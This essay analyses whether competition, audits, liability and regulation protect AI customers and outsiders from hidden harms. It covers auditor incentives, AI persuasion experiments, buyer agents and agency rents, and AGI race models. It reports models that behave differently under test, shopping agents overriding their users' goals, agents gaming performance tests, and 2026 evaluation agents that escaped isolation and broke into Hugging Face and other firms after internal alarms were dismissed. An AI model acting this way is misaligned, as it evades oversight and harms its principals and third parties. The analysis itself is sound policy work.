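If customers could tell reliable models from unreliable ones before buying, competition itself could do more to prevent harm. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) studies how much certificates would help. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it presents a theoretical model without data.

Two providers each choose between a cheap, fast model that makes more errors and a reliable one that is slower, costs more to run and requires an investment to develop. A provider that offers the reliable model can buy a certificate, such as an audited test report. The certificate is always true, but only some users understand it. The rest choose by price, speed and how attached they are to one provider.

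Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reliable model saves each user $12 a month in errors. It costs $2 more to run, and users would pay $1 to avoid its slowness, so it is better by $9 a month before the investment. If only 30% of users understand the $12 saving, users value it at an average of $3.60. Subtracting the $3 of extra cost and slowness leaves a market advantage, *g*, of 60 cents.

If neither firm spends anything on certificates, the paper's formulas simplify. The most a provider would invest in the reliable model, while its rival keeps the cheap one, is

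*g*/3 + *g*²/(18*t*)

Here *t* is how much the most attached users would give up to avoid using the other provider. If *t* is $10, the provider would spend up to about 20 cents a month on the upgrade for each user in the market. Society would gain from one provider upgrading at any cost up to about $4.59, because about half the users would get the $9 benefit. If the upgrade costs between those two amounts, both providers keep the cheap model, which Zhang, Li and Bao call a quality trap.

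Easier switching barely helps, because most users still don't know which provider is reliable. If the cost of switching, *t*, fell from $10 to $2, the provider would invest 21 cents instead of 20. If every user understood the difference in quality, it would invest up to $3.45. Zhang, Li and Bao also say that the number of firms isn't what matters, but their model always has two firms, so it can't really test this.

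Suppose the investment would cost $2 per user. The paper compares three remedies, which work quite differently in this example.

- **Certification** would have to raise the share of users who understand the quality difference from 30% to about 71%, even if the certificates cost nothing.
- **Liability** could do the same with the share still at 30%, if the provider using the cheap model expected to pay about $4.90 of the $12 in extra losses. With a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the award would need to be about $49.
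- **A minimum standard** that banned the cheap model would make both providers invest. Users would gain $9 each at a cost of $4, for a net gain of $5.

The standard adapts least of the three to how people use AI. If people used AI only for casual drafting and errors cost them $4 a month instead of $12, the same ban would result in a loss of $3 per user. Zhang, Li and Bao therefore suggest strict standards for uses such as medicine and legal research, and looser ones where users can easily check the answer.

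In the model, liability is only a cost to the firm. If customers received the damages, those who understood the risk might care less about reliability because they would be compensated for errors. The more serious weakness is the assumption that every certificate is true. Some resellers of AI models already display badges that anyone could copy, and auditors may have their own reasons to mislead.

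### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires some of its dirtier industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues examined this system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), plants were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, even though the regulator could decertify them for false reports and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

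The researchers worked with the regulator to divide 473 plants into two groups at random. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

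Under the old system, auditors who worked for the plants reported that only 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. When the engineers measured the same plants, they found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit. The reform cut these false readings by about 80%.

Duflo and colleagues also found that 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year, and that these firms reported more pollution at plants that hadn't hired them. This shows that the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest people.

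Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Honest reports mattered because the regulator used them, or at least the plants expected it to. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, and without surprise checks, an assigned auditor could have taken a bribe. Gujarat's textile plants are also very different from AI companies. But the same conflict of interest exists wherever a firm hires its own examiner, and the old rules in Gujarat already included several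 of the usual safeguards.

### Who will audit the AI companies?

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of AI companies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, as the first law in any American state to require an independent audit every year. On September 9, California's governor signed SB 813, which concerns organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

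| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers, on surprise visits |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The AI developer | The AI developer | Nobody routinely |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Presumably the developer | The state, which can remove assessors from its register |

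The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* guards against some conflicts of interest. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, and in Gujarat's old system that threat was probably enough to make auditors lenient. The Act sets no penalty for a lenient auditor and doesn't require anyone to repeat part of the audit.

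The audit also covers only part of what might worry a customer. It checks whether a developer has complied with the law's section on catastrophic risk, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The law firm Akerman points out that developers in California and New York must publish similar plans, but that neither state has a clear way to check whether they follow them. The Illinois law provides that check, but it doesn't require the auditor to examine token counts, which model a customer received, or whether advertisers affect the answers.

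Hidden consumer harms are in some ways easier to audit than catastrophic risks. A second person can repeat a token count and compare the results. An auditor with access to the provider's records could take 10,000 requests at random and check which model answered each one and how many tokens the provider billed. If the provider had substituted a cheaper model in even 0.1% of requests, the sample would almost certainly include at least one case. By contrast, two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, because that is a matter of judgement.

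California's system is voluntary. Assessors must have expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405's register also sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. A 2025 version of that bill would have let the public report misconduct by auditors, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Such reports might expose a fraudulent auditor, but they wouldn't remove auditors' ordinary incentive to please their clients.

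An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a higher one for systems that substantially exceeded it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In the model of certification, common standards like these are useful because more buyers can understand them. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments on August 24 that removed the commission and the state standards and made clear that no developer needs an assessment to operate in California. The law may still lead to good assessments, but a developer that expects an unfavorable one can choose not to request it.

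Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a looser commitment in the White House accord of September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could presumably replace the auditor, and the public would struggle to find out why.

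### Which laws cover ordinary customers?

A public agency can demand a provider's internal records, which no customer can do. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest power to use such records against hidden consumer harm. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, such as selling one model under another's name. It also bans unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has said since 1980 that a small harm to many people can count as substantial, so American law already covers diffuse harm to customers, at least in principle.

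Penalties are the weak point of FTC enforcement. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency couldn't use its usual route through the courts to recover consumers' money. Its other routes are slower or narrower, and it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. If a first offence usually leads to little more than a promise to stop, a practice that is unlikely to be discovered will often be worth trying. State attorneys general can sometimes obtain larger penalties under their own consumer laws.

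In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios described it as an AI safety inquiry, so it may never cover billing or advice. But investigators who already have a company's records could follow up an employee's complaint much more easily.

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is enough to deter most companies even if the chance of discovery is modest. However, the ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It wouldn't cover a chatbot that steers people toward a sponsored novel. It probably wouldn't cover advice to buy a fund that leaves an investor $1 worse off on every $100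 either, although a regulator might argue that the harm was significant if the investor put in their life savings.

Older European consumer law may be more useful against sponsored answers, because it bans paid placement in search results unless it is clearly disclosed, and doesn't require proof of significant harm to any one customer. Nobody has settled how far the ban applies to a chatbot's advice. The experiment with sponsored books suggests that a label alone would leave most of the effect of sponsorship in place.

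Incident-reporting rules mostly cover severe harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. The Illinois General Assembly gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but most incidents that qualify involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Neither set of rules would require a report of a month of slightly worse answers, like the one Anthropic's routing fault caused, unless it contributed to severe harm.

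When a provider hides something well, its own staff are the people most likely to expose it. Illinois protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the AI law. An engineer in the billing department who revealed that the provider was inflating token counts would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Companion chatbots are an exception, because some states have written rules for their ordinary use. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide and, every three hours, remind users they know are minors to take a break. A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 without proving a loss of that size, which addresses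 the problem of small losses. But the law doesn't forbid a chatbot from trying to keep a user who says goodbye by promising to tell them one more thing.

### Could insurers do the checking?

An insurer that pays for a provider's mistakes has reason to inspect the provider and charge more for risky practices. Insurance can also ensure that there is money to pay victims, which addresses one of Shavell's two main worries about liability. It does less about the other, that those who cause harm may never be sued, because an insurer pays only for claims. If nobody discovers a harm, there is no claim, and the insurer has no more reason to prevent it than the provider has.

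Liability policies usually exclude deliberate fraud as well, and insurers may prefer to avoid AI risks altogether. Since January 2026, the data company Verisk has offered American insurers standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. If courts rarely make AI companies pay for hidden harms, the companies will have little reason to buy that cover elsewhere.

### What could go wrong with regulation?

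Companies may shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them, which economists call regulatory capture. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists urged lawmakers to create a "de facto" national standard with bills like SB 315. California removed its planned standards from SB 813 in the final weeks before the bill passed. Neither fact proves capture, since companies can have honest reasons to prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, and a law that industry experts helped write may be more workable. But large providers would naturally prefer to choose their own auditors and to have audits that don't examine their billing.

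Rules can also protect established companies from competition, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year, but only 0.004% for one that earned $50 billion. Zhang, Li and Bao warn that excessive liability can raise barriers to entry. Three or four firms already do most of the business, so fewer entrants would leave customers with fewer alternatives when they do notice a harm.

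Illinois avoids most of this problem by requiring audits only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That seems sensible for catastrophic risk, since small companies rarely train the most powerful models. The same threshold would work badly for billing fraud, because the strongest evidence of model substitution comes from small, anonymous resellers. The law's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

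The last objection is that regulators know less than the companies they regulate. Anthropic needed weeks to find three faults in its own system, and a state agency would be unlikely to have found them sooner. Detailed rules about how to run a model would also go out of date quickly. These problems are the best argument for liability, which lets companies use what they know, but somebody has to discover the harm first.

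A regulator can narrow the gap without understanding everything the company does. In Gujarat, the engineers could check an auditor's reading by taking their own from the same chimney, without knowing how to run a textile plant. An AI regulator would need about as little knowledge of the business to enforce a rule that made providers record which model answered each request and let an outsider inspect a random sample of those records.

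Zhang, Li and Bao suggest another combination, reducing liability for providers that pass certain audits. This would reward providers for allowing outside scrutiny and limit the cost of honest mistakes. But it would also make lenient auditors more valuable, because a clean report would help a provider in court as well as with customers. If providers still chose and paid their auditors, customers could end up with a false certificate and a weaker claim for damages.

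## Does greater AI capability make hidden harms easier to conceal or easier to find?

Auditors and customers of an AI company will face a more capable system next year than they do this year. Greater capability helps a seller who wants to hide a harm, because its AI can argue more persuasively and do work that customers cannot judge. But customers can also use capable AI to read the contract, compare prices and check the bill. The reputation condition depends on the chance that a customer detects cheating, which the seller's tools lower and the customer's tools raise. The outcome depends on which tools improve faster and who controls them.

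### Better persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. Online participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it in a text chat with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by about 8 points, compared with about 14 for the AI models.

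Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could argue with the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could be due to chance. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
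|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | n/a |

The advantage seems to come from volume. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at spotting errors. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the partner had lied or made things up.

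In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about politics but less so about sales, since someone who regrets an insurance policy after six months has already paid for it. The participants were also being paid to text with strangers, and might be harder to persuade in other settings.

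Hanson argues in his Quillette essay that people are protected from skilled persuaders because they hear rival ones and take advice about whom to believe. These experiments don't test that defence, since each conversation had only one persuader, but the finding about accuracy makes it look weaker. If inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones, the arguments of two equally capable rivals will tend to offset each other and leave the customer roughly where they started. That is better than believing a false claim, but it doesn't tell the customer which seller is honest, so most of the protection has to come from the advisers.

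### Work that the buyer can't do

Customers can often check work they could have done themselves. A shop owner who has an AI system write her invoices can check them by redoing one in twenty. If she asks it for the best way to organise her business for tax, she can't redo the work, and she can't tell from a $40,000 tax bill whether the lowest legal bill was $39,000 or $30,000. People mostly pay for skilled help with things they can't do well, so as AI systems take on harder work, more of what providers sell will be a credence good.

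Some difficult work is easy to check. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to verify. Work is also easier to check when the customer cares about fewer things. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things. It should therefore be easier to tell whether an agent did a good job of selling a house than of buying one.

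Tests are becoming a less reliable substitute for checking a model's work, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. They may behave better during tests than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

### What a buyer's agent could do

Shahidi and colleagues make the case for AI agents that act for buyers, programs that can search, negotiate and pay with little supervision. An agent can read every review and every clause, ask fifty sellers for quotes at once, and keep negotiating for weeks because its time costs little. It can also give an occasional buyer some of the advantages of a frequent one. Most people buy a house about once a decade, but their agent could draw on millions of earlier transactions. Shahidi and colleagues think the case for such agents is strongest in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone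 contract that doesn't suit how they use their phones.

AI agents could make small losses much easier to catch. If a provider pads a bill by $3 a month and checking the bill takes an hour, hardly anyone will check it. An agent that checks bills for ten cents each is worth using even if only one bill in twenty is wrong. The agent's supplier could also compare records across users, and with a million willing users it could quickly collect the thousands of answers needed to detect a small bias toward an advertiser.

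Software can also check claims that people miss. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system that extracted each claim from a conversation and searched the web for evidence. A shopper's agent could do something similar during a conversation with a sales chatbot. Such checks would catch false statements, but not the subtler steering in the book experiment.

Even a very capable agent can't check records it can't see, such as the hidden reasoning that some providers bill for. Better AI helps with those records only if somebody with access uses it, such as an auditor who can now examine ten million requests instead of ten thousand. A buyer's agent also works for the buyer, so it has no more reason than the buyer to consider pollution in another state.

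### Who supplies the agent?

A buyer who can't judge a seller may not be able to judge an AI agent either. According to MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, users can't see whether the agent found the best offer or has a reason to promote sponsored products.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A shopping site's own agent works well with the site and needs no setup, but it may steer users toward products that suit the site, or leave out better ones sold elsewhere. An agent that the user brings is more likely to be on the user's side, but the site can slow it down or block it. (One of the chapter's five authors works for Amazon, which the chapter discloses.)

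Even when users bring their own agent, the company that supplies it has to make money. Shahidi and colleagues expect suppliers to have less pricing power than human agents do, because software is cheap to copy, and suggest that some agents may be free and carry advertising. An agent that sellers pay for has the same conflict of interest as the sponsored chatbots it is supposed to protect people from.

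Sellers will adapt as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that an agent acts on sources, such as a vendor's web page, that its owner never sees and might reject after reading them. A seller can write that page to influence the agent, and Shahidi and colleagues report that a new industry already tailors content for language models. They also expect firms to make prices harder to compare. Many economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers by making comparison easy, but those differences largely persisted.

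The AI buyers in Erlei and Meub's simulated markets give little reassurance, since they favored low prices without considering whether the seller could make money honestly at those prices. A product built to look for cheating might do better.

An agent may also share the faults of the system it is checking. Three or four firms supply most AI models, so both may well run on the same model. To use invented numbers, if a model gives bad advice in 100 cases, a checker built on an unrelated model might miss 20 of them. A checker built on the same model might miss 80, because whatever caused the mistake also makes it look right. Choosing an agent that runs on a different company's model helps, but less so if the companies' models are becoming more alike.

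### When better models serve users worse

In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) found a reason competing models might become more alike as they improve, and why that could leave users worse off. In their simplest setup, each user picks a provider whose answer is right for them, and chooses at random if the providers are all right or all wrong.

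Suppose three providers each answer one question, whether a certain exercise will help a user's back. The right answer is yes for 60% of users and no for 40%, but the AI models can't tell these users apart, so each provider has to give everyone the same answer. If all three say yes, each gets a third of the users. If one switches to no, it gets the 40% for whom the others are wrong. The other two share the remaining 60%, and neither can gain by switching. Every user now has a provider that gives them the right answer.

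Then the models improve, so that the best single answer, yes, is wrong for only 25% of users. If all three providers say yes, each still gets a third of the market. A provider that switched to no would get only a quarter, so none does, and 25% of users get the wrong answer whichever provider they choose. Each provider's best possible error rate has fallen from 40% to 25%, but the share of users who get a wrong answer has risen from zero to 25%.

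With *m* providers, the change happens when the best single answer is wrong for one user in *m*, which here is one in three. Improvement beyond that point helps users again. If each model had an error rate of 5%, the market's error rate would also be 5%. So the result doesn't imply that better models are bad for users in the long run. Jagadeesan and colleagues also found reversals of this kind in simulations with image-recognition models.

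The example assumes that users know which provider is right for them, which they don't when a harm is hidden. If users chose blindly, saying no wouldn't attract the 40%, and providers would have no reason to differ. The result therefore applies mainly to mistakes that users can see. But it also suggests a problem for second opinions. When two providers disagree about the exercise, the user learns that one of them is wrong and can look further. If better models agree more often, a second opinion will expose fewer of the mistakes that remain.

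### Do agents keep more as they get smarter?

When owners can't see what the people running their business are doing, those people can keep some of the gains for themselves. Economists call what they keep agency rents. Some people fear that agency rents will grow with the gap in intelligence between AI systems and their owners. Hanson replies in Quillette that the economics literature "so far offers no support for this claim".

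Hanson makes this argument at more length in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a blog post responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to control, including hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination between agents, but Hanson says that greater intelligence isn't one of them. Their models typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, yet still predict modest rents. He asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old who needs managers for a fortune, and doubts that the child would do worse with smarter managers.

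In a simple version of the standard model, a client wants a report that costs an agent $10 to write carefully. The client can't judge the report's quality, only whether it looks sound, so it pays a bonus if the report looks sound. Careful work passes that test 90% of the time and careless work 30%. Care raises the agent's chance of a bonus by 60 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $16.67 to make the $10 worth spending. At that bonus, a careful agent earns $15 on average and keeps a rent of $5 after the cost of care. A rival can't usefully offer to work for a smaller bonus, because it would then have no reason to be careful.

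In general, the rent is *c* × *s*/(*h* − *s*), where *c* is the cost of careful work, and *h* and *s* are the chances that careful and careless work look sound. If a more capable agent can make careless work look sound 60% of the time instead of 30%, the rent rises from $5 to $20. At 80%, it is $80. A checking tool that caught half of the careless reports that would otherwise pass, without flagging any careful ones, would bring the 60% back to 30% and the rent back to $5. The agent may also get better at honest work. If careful work cost it only $2, the rent would be $4 even with careless work passing 60% of the time.

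So ordinary agency models can produce rents that grow with capability if capability increases the difficulty of telling bad work from good faster than it lowers the cost of good work. But economists have to assume this condition, and the models can't show whether it holds for AI.

Rents can also be a poor measure of harm. *Providing Certainty* (2026) notes that in standard models of hidden action, an agent earns no rent unless limited liability sets a minimum for its pay. Without that minimum, the client can remove the rent by lowering pay equally for every outcome, for example by charging the agent $5 for the contract. But if careless work looked as good as careful work, no bonus would produce careful work, and the client could get a bad report from an agent who earned no rent.

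Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, looked for models in which the agent is smarter than the principal, the person it works for. After searching extensively and asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The vast majority of models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Even a perfectly rational agent in such a model can't do anything the principal hasn't thought of, which rules out many hidden harms.

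*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly criticises classic models for assuming that the principal knows the agent's bias. This assumption is unrealistic for AI because, as Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), even the developers can't be sure what a system is optimising. A comment under Hanson's post describes an experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which shopping agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the people they were working for. Both systems are long out of date, but the experiment illustrates a difference from the textbook model, in which the employer would have known about the conflict beforehand.

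Hanson replied to Carlier and Davidson in the comments that people can criticise any theory for its assumptions, and that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do. If existing models missed a large part of real agency problems for that reason, he argued, economists would have had every incentive to write better ones. He has also said that models with less rational principals don't show huge additional rents. This has some force, since people have always hired doctors and lawyers who know far more than they do, and mostly benefit from it.

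Hanson is therefore roughly right about what the literature contains, but the lack of findings is weak evidence because economists have hardly studied the question. They could study it with simulations. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021) describes one that limits the intelligence of the principal and the agent separately by limiting the information each has. Historical evidence might also help. A comment under *And the AI would have got away with it too if* suggests comparing how often advisers deposed child monarchs and adult emperors, which would directly test the twelve-year-old example.

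The best evidence from real markets is about differences in knowledge, not intelligence. The Athens taxi drivers overcharged English speakers more often than Greek speakers, though the two groups needn't have differed in intelligence. Theory also emphasizes knowledge. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a principal who knows as much as the agent can in theory write a contract that works even when the two want different things. A smarter agent is probably more dangerous mainly when it can also widen the gap between what each side knows. The twelve-year-old may do well with brilliant managers if an equally brilliant accountant, whom the managers didn't choose, checks the books.

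Owners who pay for more checking may gain less than they expect. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to raising a score that their owners don't value, for example by passing a performance test without doing the job. Market prices partly restrain this diversion. When agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each additional unit of useful AI work then brings in more profit, which the agents also value.

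The same mechanism partly offsets the effect of checking. If every firm checks its agents more closely, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents regain some of their incentive to divert capacity. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off. Pinter's central estimates imply that agents divert relatively little, but these estimates deserve very little weight because they come from asking leading AI models for plausible numbers. The basic model also assumes that owners know their agents' goals.

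### How could anyone tell which side is gaining?

Buyers' tools currently look stronger for prices and bills that an agent can see, while sellers' tools look stronger for advice and for anything recorded only on the provider's computers. This judgement rests on scattered evidence. Better evidence is possible, but counting known scandals won't provide it, because the count would rise whether sellers cheated more or buyers caught more of the cheating.

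Researchers could plant harms, as Schneider did with the loose battery cable. Each year they could hide a padded bill, an undisclosed sponsor or a weaker model as well as current technology allows, then ask ordinary customers to find it with current tools. If customers found a growing share at a falling cost, hidden harms would be getting easier to find. Auditors could run the same test on AI checkers from different companies. If the checkers increasingly missed the same faults, consulting a second one would become less useful.

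Undercover shopping could show whether agents help in real markets. Some shoppers would use their own agent, some the platform's, and others none. If people with their own agents paid less for the same quality, and still did after sellers adapted, the agents would be helping. If people who used the platform's agent did no better than those without one, the platform or its sponsors would probably be keeping the benefit. Another bad sign would be large shopping sites starting to block outside agents but not their own.

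Testing Hanson's defence requires a different experiment. Researchers could repeat the persuasion study but give each listener a rival persuader, or an assistant that checks claims as they appear. They could then measure whether inaccurate claims become less persuasive than accurate ones, which they weren't when people had to judge for themselves.

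## Does competition protect outsiders when an AI developer's mistakes fall on them?

Hanson assumes that the harm from an AI system's mistakes falls mostly on its makers and customers. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of organisations that were neither their makers nor their customers, so this assumption can be checked against real cases.

### Who paid for the 2026 break-ins?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into the systems of a Modal Labs customer.

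Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

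The public learned who was responsible ten days after the main intrusion began, but OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI now says some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

The direct cost to OpenAI has been modest so far. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents did. OpenAI hadn't publicly agreed to either when Jacobs wrote. The full $100 million would equal about five weeks of OpenAI's advertising revenue at its August rate. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*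 reports that Delangue had said his company lacked the time and resources for a court fight.

On September 29, LASST, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST says it wasn't a victim of the agents. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access, which would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit has no basis. Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed the company.

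Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on July 30. Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, so at least one breach had gone undisclosed for three months or more. Harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. Meta also reported that a model had broken into real systems during testing, and OpenAI said in September that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

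Hanson's premise holds only in part. The maker, OpenAI, did suffer in the Hugging Face case, because the agents also attacked its own network and read 956 stored secrets. That attack finally triggered the investigation that led OpenAI to Hugging Face. But OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on its products. Customers could read about the attack in the news, blame the right company and switch to a rival, but they had lost nothing that would make them want to switch. Hugging Face did lose something, but it chose not to sue.

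Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It had security staff and could run an AI model on its own machines to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the agents. A small firm might have missed the break-in, or noticed it but never learned whose agents were responsible.

### Why race towards something dangerous?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains why developers may not be careful enough even about a catastrophe that would ruin them too. In its model, several firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first and winning a large prize, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. A catastrophe hurts every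 firm, whichever one causes it.

If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it expects to lose by achieving AGI but races anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. With two firms, both spend enough on safety to keep the risk at 40%, so the winner expects to gain $20 billion. With five firms, safety spending falls and the risk rises to 60%. The winner now expects to lose $20 billion, and all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets a rival win expects to lose $60 billion, because it faces the same risk with no chance of earning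 the $100 billion. "So, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," Dziuda says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

In the model, competition can sometimes lower the danger. A cautious government project lowers it if the project leads private firms to be more careful. A firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly can also persuade its rivals to slow down. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but below the critical number it also makes the result safer, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety. Above that number, it makes the result less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that merging firms or limiting their resources can help in some markets and not in others.

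Gan (2026) puts numbers on a related model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable during the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two competing laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three competing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
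| Four or five competing laboratories | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One rule that binds every laboratory | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other probabilities depend on it. The comparison between the rows is more useful than any single figure.

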